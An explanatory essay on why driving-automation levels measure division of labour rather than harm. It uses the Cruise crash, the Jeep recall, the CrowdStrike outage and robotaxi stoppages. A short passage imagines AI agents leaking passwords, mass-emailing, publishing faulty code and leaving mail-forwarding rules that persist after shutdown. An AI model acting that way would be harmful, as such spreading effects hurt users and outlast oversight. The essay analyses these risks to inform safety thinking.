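# Bounded harm from vehicles and spreading harm from software agents: what the difference means for autonomy levels

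## What driving automation levels classify and where harm enters

The levels of driving automation describe, on a scale from 0 to 5, how a person and a machine divide the work of driving. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued the scale in January 2014 as SAE J3016 and has revised it several times. The numbers are now in everyday use. A car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, operates at Level 1 while the cruise control is on. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel operates at Level 4.

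Researchers now also use the driving automation scale for AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools to complete a task. If a programmer tells a coding agent to repair a fault, the agent may read the files, change them, run the tests and publish the new version. The scale partly suits agents because, as with driving, someone hands over part of a job and wants to know how much supervision it still needs. But a car injures people it can hit, and its speed, mass and position limit how many it injures and how badly. An agent can put a password on a public page or write to thousands of people in a minute, and the effects may keep spreading after it has finished. How well the levels apply to agents depends on what they originally classified.

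### How the levels divide the work

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) classifies driving automation by who performs what it calls the dynamic driving task. This task consists of steering, braking and accelerating in traffic from moment to moment, while watching the road and reacting to events. It does not include choosing a destination, and it is the same at every level. The standards reseller Nimonik dates the current edition 20 September 2026.

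SAE distinguishes three actors: the human user, the driving automation system, and the rest of the vehicle, which counts as separate even where it shares a processor with the driving automation system. A level depends on each actor's role in the driving task and in the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. The table lists the 2021 level names beside the roles as SAE describes them in 2026.

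| Level | Name in 2021 | Who drives while the feature is on | Who responds when it cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The human | The human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The human, with help on steering or on speed | The human, who supervises throughout |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The human, with help on both steering and speed | The human, who supervises throughout |
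| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system, under defined conditions | The human, after an alert or an obvious malfunction |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, under defined conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

The largest step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 feature can keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead for an hour of motorway, but the person in the seat is still the driver, because she has to watch the road and step in when the feature gets something wrong. FAME's *Driver support feature*, a glossary entry from a European project on automated mobility, describes Level 1 and Level 2 features as supporting a driver without replacing one. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the entire driving task, and SAE uses the term "Automated Driving System" only for these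 levels.

The level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car can operate at several levels. It may be at Level 0 in a village street, Level 2 on the motorway, and Level 4 when a parking feature drives the last hundred metres. The common phrase "a Level 4 car" is therefore imprecise in SAE's terms.

A role is what the design expects a person to do, regardless of what they actually do. SAE gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on: she still has the role of driver, even though she is neglecting it. This makes the scale usable, since an engineer can classify a feature from its design without observing how each owner uses it. But the level doesn't measure how well anyone performs their role. The same would hold for a person whose job is to approve each of an agent's commands but who clicks "yes" without reading them.

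SAE's driving automation levels do not measure safety. Automatic emergency braking is designed to prevent crashes or make them less severe, but SAE leaves it out of the levels because it acts briefly rather than taking over part of the driving on a sustained basis. A car with emergency braking can therefore be at the same level as a car without it.

### The design domain, the fallback and the minimal risk condition

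The "defined conditions" of Levels 3 and 4 are called the operational design domain, or ODD. This is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, for which engineers design a driving system. *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for describing these domains, covers both static attributes, such as tunnels, and dynamic ones, such as rain and traffic. ISO aims the standard mainly at Levels 3 and 4 and treats the domain of a Level 5 system as unlimited. "Unlimited" has to mean as wide as a human driver's domain, since SAE describes Level 5 by the conditions in which humans can drive, and neither a human nor a Level 5 system can drive on a flooded road.

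*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the version of J3016 published jointly by SAE and ISO, illustrates the idea with two examples. One is a Level 3 feature that drives in heavy traffic on controlled-access motorways. The other is a Level 4 feature that works inside a mapped boundary around a city centre. In both, the domain describes the surroundings that the system can handle, and engineers can define it narrowly or widely without changing the level.

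When a Level 3 system reaches the edge of its domain or something in it breaks, a person has to perform the fallback. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user, who may have been looking elsewhere but has to be able to take over. If the user does not respond, the vehicle may use what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in its lane. A Level 4 system performs the fallback itself. In an example from SAE and ISO, it still brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition after a complete power failure.

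The minimal risk condition is the stopped state to which a user or a driving system brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. "Minimal" is relative to the circumstances. A car stopped in a live lane is safer than one driving with failed sensors but less safe than one stopped on the hard shoulder, and SAE allows both kinds of stop. The definition covers the vehicle's motion and the crashes that further motion might cause, but not harm already done or what the people around the vehicle need next.

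### A taxonomy without a scale of harm

The 2026 edition is 52 pages long, compared with 41 for SAE's 2021 edition under the same title. The most noticeable change in the scope text is the wording of the levels. The 2021 names relied on words of degree (partial, conditional, high, full). SAE says it replaced each name with a short description of the roles to make the differences between levels easier to understand. It warns that even the new descriptions are not the definitions, which come later in the document.

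The new wording looks like an improvement. "Conditional" seemed to set Level 3 apart from Level 4, although a Level 4 feature depends on conditions just as much. Now both levels share the same phrase about defined conditions and differ in what a human still has to do. Words of degree also suggest a quantity that increases with each level, and readers can easily take that quantity to be danger or safety. SAE had already made changes to address "frequently misunderstood concepts" in the 2021 edition, on which it worked with ISO in a joint group formed in 2018. The basis of the classification has not changed, and the sentence that ties the levels to the roles of the three actors is word for word the same in the 2021 and 2026 scope texts.

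The 2026 scope text also ends with a note, absent from the 2021 text, that the document provides a taxonomy and definitions and "is not a safety standard". The note adds that SAE does not intend the document as guidance on how a driving system should operate a vehicle safely. SAE already intended the taxonomy to be descriptive and informative rather than normative in its 2018 edition, so the note makes an existing limit harder to overlook but adds no new limit to the levels.

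J3016 contains no severity scale. The chapters of the 2021 text cover definitions, the taxonomy, each level, the significance of the operational design domain and terms that SAE advises against. None covers how bad an outcome might be. A shuttle that crosses a closed campus at walking pace can be at Level 4, and so can a loaded lorry at motorway speed, although a collision with the lorry would be far worse. A lower-level feature can even do more harm than a higher-level one, since a fault in a Level 1 cruise control at 120 kilometres an hour may kill someone, while a fault in a Level 4 parking feature may only damage a bumper.

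Engineers assess severity under a separate standard, ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They rate how bad an injury could be, how common the situation is, and how likely people are to avoid the harm. The standard applies to the power steering of a car with no driving automation as well as to the brakes of a robotaxi. A feature's automation level specifies only who is supposed to be driving, so a manufacturer has to assess how dangerous the feature is separately. Applying the levels to another technology without ISO 26262 carries over the division of labour but leaves out the assessment of harm that accompanies it in the car industry.

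### Carrying the levels over to agents

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapted the driving levels into a six-step scale of autonomy for AI agents. The scale runs from no autonomy to full autonomy, according to how far an agent can act without outside direction or control. Autonomy is one of four properties in their scheme. The others are efficacy (how strongly an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can take on). Together, the four properties form a profile of the agent, and an agent can rate high on one and low on another.

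Adapting the driving scale to software agents changes what it classifies. In J3016 the task is fixed, and everyone knows roughly what driving involves. An agent's task is whatever its user assigns, so of two agents with the same amount of autonomy, one may be tidying a spreadsheet and the other administering a hospital's servers. The borrowed scale also grades autonomy, although SAE lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term, along with "self-driving" and "robotic". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate measure of efficacy is closer to the question of damage, but it covers an agent's power to change its environment, not what happens to a particular change after other people and systems act on it.

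Three terms help to describe that course. Reach is how many people, organisations and systems an action affects. An agent that sends the wrong price list to 4,000 customers has reached 4,000 people, whether or not they mind. Propagation is an effect passing from one affected person or system to others. For example, if an agent publishes a faulty version of a small software library and another company's systems download it automatically, the fault can end up in that company's product without any further action by the agent. Persistence is how long an effect continues after the system that caused it has stopped. An agent might set up a rule that forwards incoming mail to an outside address as part of a test. If nobody deletes the rule, it will keep forwarding mail for months after someone shuts the agent down.

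The three vary separately. The price list has wide reach but may have little persistence if the company sends a correction the same afternoon, while the forwarding rule affects only one mailbox but lasts. An agent's autonomy level does not determine any of the three, because a person who approves every step can also approve the mass email.

All three terms also apply to vehicles. A crash reaches the people it injures and, more mildly, those in the traffic jam behind it, and an injury can persist for life. But a car that has stopped may have done permanent harm without being about to hurt anyone else, so any comparison with agents has to distinguish lasting harm from harm that is still being caused.

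### Four assumptions that come with the levels

Since J3016 has no measure of severity, anyone who reads danger off a level number has to supply the missing part, usually without noticing. Four assumptions can do that work:

1. The physics of the vehicle, meaning its speed, mass and position, caps the harm that a failure can cause.
2. Once the vehicle has stopped, it creates no new harm.
3. The operational design domain limits where harm can occur.
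4. One vehicle is the right unit for counting harm.

SAE states none of these assumptions. People may take them for granted when they use the levels to talk about risk, but it would be unfair to hold SAE to claims about harm when it says J3016 is not a safety standard. Still, each assumption has some basis in J3016 or in the ordinary facts of driving, which is why people can accept it without discussing it.

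People can compare cars without mentioning the limit that physics sets on the harm from a crash. A family car with a Level 2 feature weighs about as much as the same car with a Level 4 feature and travels at similar speeds, so the comparison can focus on how the driver and the system divide the work. A software agent has no mass or speed to limit the harm it can cause. Whether something else limits that harm, such as the agent's permissions or the number of messages it may send in an hour, depends on how somebody has set it up.

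The idea that stopping ends new harm relies on the minimal risk condition. SAE's most demanding fallback, in which no human helps, ends with the vehicle at rest, without the energy to run into anyone. A safe failure can therefore seem to be the same thing as a stop. The obvious counterpart for software agents is the command that halts an agent's process, and the analogy suggests that this command ends new harm from an agent just as stopping does for a car.

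A design domain limits where a system can operate, and this is easily mistaken for a limit on where it can cause harm. For a Level 4 feature confined to a city centre, the two limits nearly coincide, because a car does its damage where it is. The corresponding limit for an agent might be a list of tools or a single folder of files, and the effects of what the agent does in that folder may extend beyond it.

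It is also natural to count by vehicle, because a level describes a feature on a particular vehicle during a particular stretch of road. SAE's J3016 has a term, "dispatching entity", for an organisation that places driverless vehicles into service, and the 2021 text mentions software that dispatches many of them over a day. But the standard doesn't assign levels to fleets. A Level 4 shuttle is classified the same way whether the company runs one or a thousand with the same software.

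## A robotaxi crash in San Francisco in 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove another six metres with her underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody inside. The crash tests the common beliefs that a vehicle's speed and mass limit the harm it does and that bringing it to a safe stop ends the danger.

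Most of the published detail comes from an investigation that Cruise paid for. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services in the state. The report combines a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of how Cruise dealt with regulators and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objected to the heavy redactions in the technical part and described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two parts into a single timeline and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. That caution applies more to Exponent's judgements about what a driver could have done than to the speeds and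 times, which come largely from the car's recordings.

### From the first impact to the final stop

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman walked into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. Smith worried that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" had become shorthand for the crash, because the phrase leaves out the human driver who hit her first.

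The table follows the timeline from Exponent, with the first two robotaxi speeds as Koopman gives them.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 9 km/h (5.5 mph) |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 km/h (13.5 mph) |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h (21.7 mph) | 28 km/h (17.6 mph) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 30 km/h (18.4 mph) |
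| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 31 km/h (19.1 mph) |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 30 km/h (18.6 mph) |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops for the first time | 0 |
| +1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her | Up to 12 km/h (7.7 mph) |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 m (20 ft) further on | 0 |

The robotaxi stayed below the speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) throughout. Its left front wheel ran over the woman about a quarter of a second after the bumper hit her. The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second.

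Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented contact only if the command had come by the time she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues from the same figure that a car with a computer's reaction time could have stopped. He adds that the robotaxi's camera had captured the Nissan hitting her a few feet away.

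Exponent's summary says that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the last moment when the robotaxi could have braked in time to avoid her. The planning software had compared the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian with the robotaxi's, but it hadn't checked whether the Nissan might hit the pedestrian.

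### Why the robotaxi moved again

Cruise had designed its software to respond to each collision according to how likely it was to have injured someone. The response depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. According to Exponent, the woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg. The software located her at the side of the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore directed the car to pull over and stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than an emergency stop.

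The car was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane had the wrong label in the software's map, so the software did not accept the position and sent the car forward. If either error had not occurred, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The system ran as designed, but the design was not good enough for the situation. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, but Koopman classes this problem as a "functional insufficiency", the subject of a separate standard, ISO 21448.

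The car stopped dragging the woman almost by luck. Her body resisted its movement and made a front wheel spin, and a mismatch in wheel rotation then put the system into a degraded state, which triggered a stop. Koopman, drawing on the Quinn Emanuel report, writes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The software never identified a person under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time.

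Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. Waiting would have blocked the road for a few seconds, which would have done little harm. People in San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for stopped cars that blocked the road, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. One of the assistants had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV", according to notes that Quinn Emanuel quotes, so a person with the authority to hold the car still would have had good reason to.

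The car's weight still pinned her after its final stop. Koopman records that a tyre came to rest on at least one of her legs. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote assistants to keep the car where it was. Firefighters lifted it off her with heavy rescue tools.

### How speed and mass limit the harm

Two formulas from school physics describe the limit on what a moving car can do. Its kinetic energy, the energy it has because it is moving, is half its mass times the square of its speed:

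E = ½mv²

Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

d = v² / 2a

A 2,000 kg car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) has about 193 kilojoules (kJ) of kinetic energy. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 14 metres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes begin to work. Doubling the speed to 100 km/h quadruples the energy to about 772 kJ and the braking distance to about 55 metres.

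The robotaxi hit the woman at about 30 km/h. At that speed, a 2,000 kg car carries about 69 kJ of kinetic energy and could stop in about 5 metres at the same deceleration. Exponent measured the robotaxi's average deceleration as 0.44 g, or about 4.3 metres per second squared, which implies a longer stopping distance of roughly 8 metres.

The braking formula also explains why the last chance to avoid the collision came so early. When the woman landed in its lane, the robotaxi was about 6.5 metres from the point where it hit her. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 4.8 metres to stop. The robotaxi would have covered the remaining 1.7 metres in about a fifth of a second, so its software and brakes would have had only that long to respond.

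Because energy depends on the square of speed, slowing down modestly before the crash would have helped a good deal. At 20 km/h the car would have had less than half as much energy as at 30 km/h. This is one reason Koopman criticises the robotaxi for more than doubling its speed as it approached the crosswalk while the woman was still crossing its lane. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and slowing down leaves time to react to something unexpected.

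A pedestrian's risk of death also rises with impact speed, but it can't be determined from the energy alone. It depends too on the pedestrian's age and health, which part of the car hits them and whether the car then runs over them. In this crash, the car dragged the pedestrian at up to 12 km/h. At that speed, a 2,000 kg car carries about 12 kJ, roughly a sixth of its energy at the moment of impact. Koopman nevertheless writes that the manoeuvre "undoubtedly" made her injuries much worse. Being dragged along the road for seconds can cause injuries that a brief bump at the same speed would not.

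The energy formula is also limited because it gives the car's energy at only one moment, and a running motor can keep supplying more. Whether the robotaxi would drag the woman for 6 metres or 30 depended on when the software triggered a stop, not on the car's kinetic energy.

Physics did limit where the harm could happen, since the robotaxi could injure only someone in or beside the strip of road it drove over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the pedestrian survived. Neither stopping the car nor anything Cruise did later could undo her injuries, but they could not spread to anyone else. The crash's reach was therefore one directly injured person, and the harm persisted after the car stopped.

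### When a stop is safe

The robotaxi dragged the woman while pulling out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, J3016 requires only a stable stop with a lower risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. Pulling out of traffic probably would have reduced the chance of another car hitting the robotaxi, but it was the wrong thing to do with a person underneath.

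Smith, in a post for Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, found a related ambiguity in the 2021 edition of J3016. There, the minimal risk condition can vary with the type of failure and the circumstances. Smith argues that people use the one term for two different things, and he proposes a name for each:

- The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state that the driving system can reach, given its own limitations, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.
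- The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state that it should reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, but with no allowance for its own limitations.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is then both attainable and expected, and the driving system has worked properly. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, and stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. Smith would still expect the car to stop on the shoulder, because the rest of the car works and the road allows it, so he counts stopping in the lane as a failure of the driving system.

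Smith thinks the levels themselves depend on this distinction. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If any stop counted as one, every system that can stop by itself would meet the requirement, and Level 3 would disappear. To avoid this, he proposes that the car should at least stop outside an active traffic lane, unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it.

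The Cruise crash is an awkward case for that minimum because the car was physically able to pull over, and the harm came from doing so. Smith's scheme can still give the right answer if a trapped person counts as part of the surroundings, because the expected condition is then to stay put. A clearer definition would have given Cruise's engineers a goal, but the car would still have needed to detect the person underneath it.

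Companies had known for years that the definition left a lot open. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) distinguished between parking out of traffic and stopping in the car's own path. The consortium preferred parking, but accepted a stop in the lane for cases such as a broken axle or a flooded road. It noted that J3016 gives no criteria for judging whether a particular stop is acceptable, and asked standards bodies to develop criteria for choosing between parking and stopping in the lane. Its list of cases includes a car too damaged in a crash to move, but not a working car with a person under it.

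In more recent work, the safety of a stop depends on location and traffic. *Automated vehicles* (2026) rates a stop in a motorway lane as riskier than one on a slower road, because the difference in speed between the stopped car and the traffic is larger. Even heading for the safer hard shoulder carries a risk, because a failing car may swerve into a worse position. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) explains that using a stop as the fallback assumes that less motion means less risk and that surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary car. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) separates a minimal risk condition from a "safe state", because a car may have reached the best stop available and still pose more risk than people will accept.

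### The suspension and the recall

On 24 October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit to run its commercial driverless service. One of its two grounds was that the cars were not safe for public operation. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives nearly the same figures for the dragging as Exponent, 20 feet and 7 mph. The department was more cautious than Koopman about the injuries, writing that the pull-over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

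The other ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the order, the video Cruise showed officials on 3 October ended at the first stop, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the full video, or tried to, over a poor internet connection. But it found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with regulators, and that the company's representatives had relied on the video instead of describing what happened.

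The California DMV also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing on the same day. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for either suspension but still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver. KQED reported that the state's utilities commission then suspended the company's permit to carry passengers. Two days after the DMV acted, Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere.

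The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had opened its own investigation on 16 October. It later reviewed data on five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 on the grounds that Cruise had issued a recall and had gone out of business (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

The crash injured one person, but on 2 November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 driving systems because they all ran the same collision software. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the flaw could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. The remedy was a software update, and Cruise said the car would have remained stationary on 2 October if it had had the update.

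## Failures that reach many machines at once

The flaw behind Cruise's recall could cause harm only after an unusual sequence of events, which happened to one car on 2 October 2023. If the trigger had been something that affects a whole city, such as a power cut or a lost connection, many cars could have failed in the same hour.

A *common-cause failure* is one in which a single event or fault makes several machines, or several parts of one machine, fail. The average number of failures doesn't show whether machines fail separately or together. Suppose a company runs 800 robotaxis and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given evening. If the cars stall for unrelated reasons, the company can expect an average of 0.8 stalled cars an evening and will almost never see ten at once. If instead the only possible fault stops all 800 cars together, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each evening, the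 average is still 0.8. But no cars stall on about 999 evenings in 1,000, and on the remaining one the whole fleet blocks the streets. The standard deviation of the nightly count rises from about 0.9 cars to about 25.

Machines can fail together because they run the same software, depend on the same remote service, or face the same outside condition. Cars have failed together for all three reasons, and office computers have failed together on a far larger scale.

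### The Jeep recall of 2015

In July 2015, two software experts showed that they could control many of a Jeep Cherokee's functions from miles away. Matthews (2015) reported in *Jeep Hack* that the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. NHTSA received the experts' written account on 20 July, and Fiat Chrysler filed the recall three days later.

The weakness was in the software of an internet-connected radio that Fiat Chrysler had fitted to a range of models from 2013 to 2015, including pickup trucks and a sports car. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the weakness could give outsiders access to some of the vehicle's networked controls.

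The mobile connection meant that an attacker did not need to be near the car. Someone who tampers with brakes in a car park has to go to each car in turn, which limits how many cars one person can affect. An attack over a mobile network does not have that limit, and because the radios ran the same software, an attack that worked on one vehicle might work on others.

The flaw affected 1.4 million vehicles, but NHTSA listed no related complaints, crashes or injuries, only the public demonstration. Even in an attack, each vehicle could have hit only what was near it. However, an attacker with access to many vehicles could have caused many crashes and timed them for when the vehicles were moving fast.

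The connection also made part of the fix faster. MotorwayAmerica's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles to install anti-hacking software* (2015) reported that the company had blocked remote access to certain vehicle systems at the network level, without owners or dealers having to do anything. *Chrysler (FCA US, LLC)*, a copy of the recall text, says that the wireless provider had closed the open connection to the vehicles, but that this might not have covered every vehicle and did not address other ways of getting in.

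Closing the vulnerabilities in the recalled Fiat Chrysler vehicles required new software in each one, which owners could install from a USB drive or have a dealer install. Owners whose Jeeps still drove well had little reason to hurry. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), Fiat Chrysler had counted 537,305 repaired vehicles, or 38%, by its report of October 2015, and 80% nine months later. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives 1,397,612 out of 1,416,832, or nearly 99%, by July 2017, two years after the recall began.

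### One file on millions of Windows computers

The outage of 19 July 2024 followed an update to Falcon, a program from the security company CrowdStrike that watches computers for signs of an attack. The outage involved no vehicle, attacker or AI agent. Falcon's sensor, the part installed on each machine, regularly receives small "channel files" that adjust what it looks for. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) describes the file released that day as part of the company's regular operations.

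According to SecurityWeek, CrowdStrike's validation software checked the file before release, but the inputs it checked did not match those the sensor would supply. CrowdStrike had also left out a test that might have revealed the mismatch. Because of the mismatch, the sensor on customers' machines tried to read beyond the end of its data. Falcon works in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error like this can crash the whole computer instead of closing one program.

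TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were caught in a loop of crashing and restarting, and Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million. CrowdStrike delivered the faulty file to all of them through a channel that its customers had installed for protection, so the fault did not have to pass from one computer to the next, as a virus does. Sending the file to a few thousand machines first would probably have revealed the problem, because the crashes began almost at once.

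CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. The company told customers in its *Technical Details* that machines still working by then were no longer at risk. But this did not repair the machines that had crashed, and a computer that crashes whenever it starts may not run long enough to download a correction. Someone therefore had to start many of the machines in a recovery mode and delete the file, often in person. Although the file had gone out automatically, much of the repair depended on how many machines a technician could get to in a day.

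Many systems were working again within hours. By 24 July, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the update (CrowdStrike, *Remediation and Guidance Hub*, 2024), and by 29 July it was about 99% (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery. Both percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, which makes the recovery of the affected machines look somewhat faster than it was.

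The harm from a computer crash depends on what people were using the computer for, since the crash itself does not injure the person at the keyboard. Falcon ran on machines at airlines and hospitals as well as in offices, and two identical computers can matter to very different numbers of people. This makes the total harm much harder to estimate than the damage from a known number of car crashes.

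### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from the internet company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped where they were in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at about 9 pm, and a preliminary investigation attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out.

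The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) noted that the cars had not pulled over. The danger came from the traffic still moving around them. Stopping in the lane may be the best one faulty car can do, but when 100 cars do it at once, other drivers have to get around 100 obstacles.

Accounts of the damage differ. The police reported no injuries, which could be true even though one video clip appeared to show a highway collision caused by the stoppage. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) reported that there were no accidents either, which conflicts with the clip.

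Help was slow to reach the passengers. One saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. A student told Wired that it took 30 minutes to reach a customer service representative, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). Another passenger got through only after more than 20 calls, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A help line that can handle one stranded passenger may be unable to help 100 who call within a few minutes.

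The most likely cause was a failure in a shared remote service. 凤凰网 describes the fault as a failure in the cloud system. According to Tech Brew, robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance on central systems, so a fault there can stop many cars together. But The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. To people on the street, a bad software update sent to all the cars could have looked much the same.

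The consequences outlasted the traffic jam. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*, citing Bloomberg News, reported that China had stopped issuing new autonomous vehicle licences, which kept every company from adding cars or entering new cities. Regulators ordered a safety review of the whole industry, finished it in late June and then gradually resumed licensing. Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan on 1 April, and 凤凰网 reported on 3 August that passengers could again call its cars in three districts. Engineers could not have calculated the delay to Baidu's competitors from the speed or mass of the stopped cars, because it resulted from a decision by regulators.

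### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Three months before the Wuhan stoppage, Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco, although nothing in the cars had broken. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), mobile networks failed too.

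Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When a car is unsure, it can ask a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and it waits for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had adopted this precaution early in its deployment and that the precaution had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a timeline of the day. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and the answers slowed. At 5:46 pm, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its passenger service about nine minutes later. It told the cars to pull over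 and park, then returned them to its depots in groups. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

A few seconds of caution can become a long wait when cars have to queue for help. If ten remote assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 20 a minute. As long as the cars send 15 requests a minute, nobody waits for long. If they send 30, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will stand at its junction for 10 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has. But any team sized for ordinary days will have this problem when a blackout makes hundreds of cars ask for help at once.

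Waymo counted 829 cars that operated in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a stop from which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo said the total includes stops with causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion.

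The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a different figure, more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, in its summary of a hearing in March 2026. It may have counted stops as cars, because 1,500 is close to Waymo's number of stops and almost twice its number of cars. SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals matches the remaining 4% of Waymo's stops. The figures do not show whether this stoppage was larger than the one in Wuhan, where the police counted stopped cars and gave only a minimum.

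According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City officials said Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation on the Ukrainian site GSMinfo, adds that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line.

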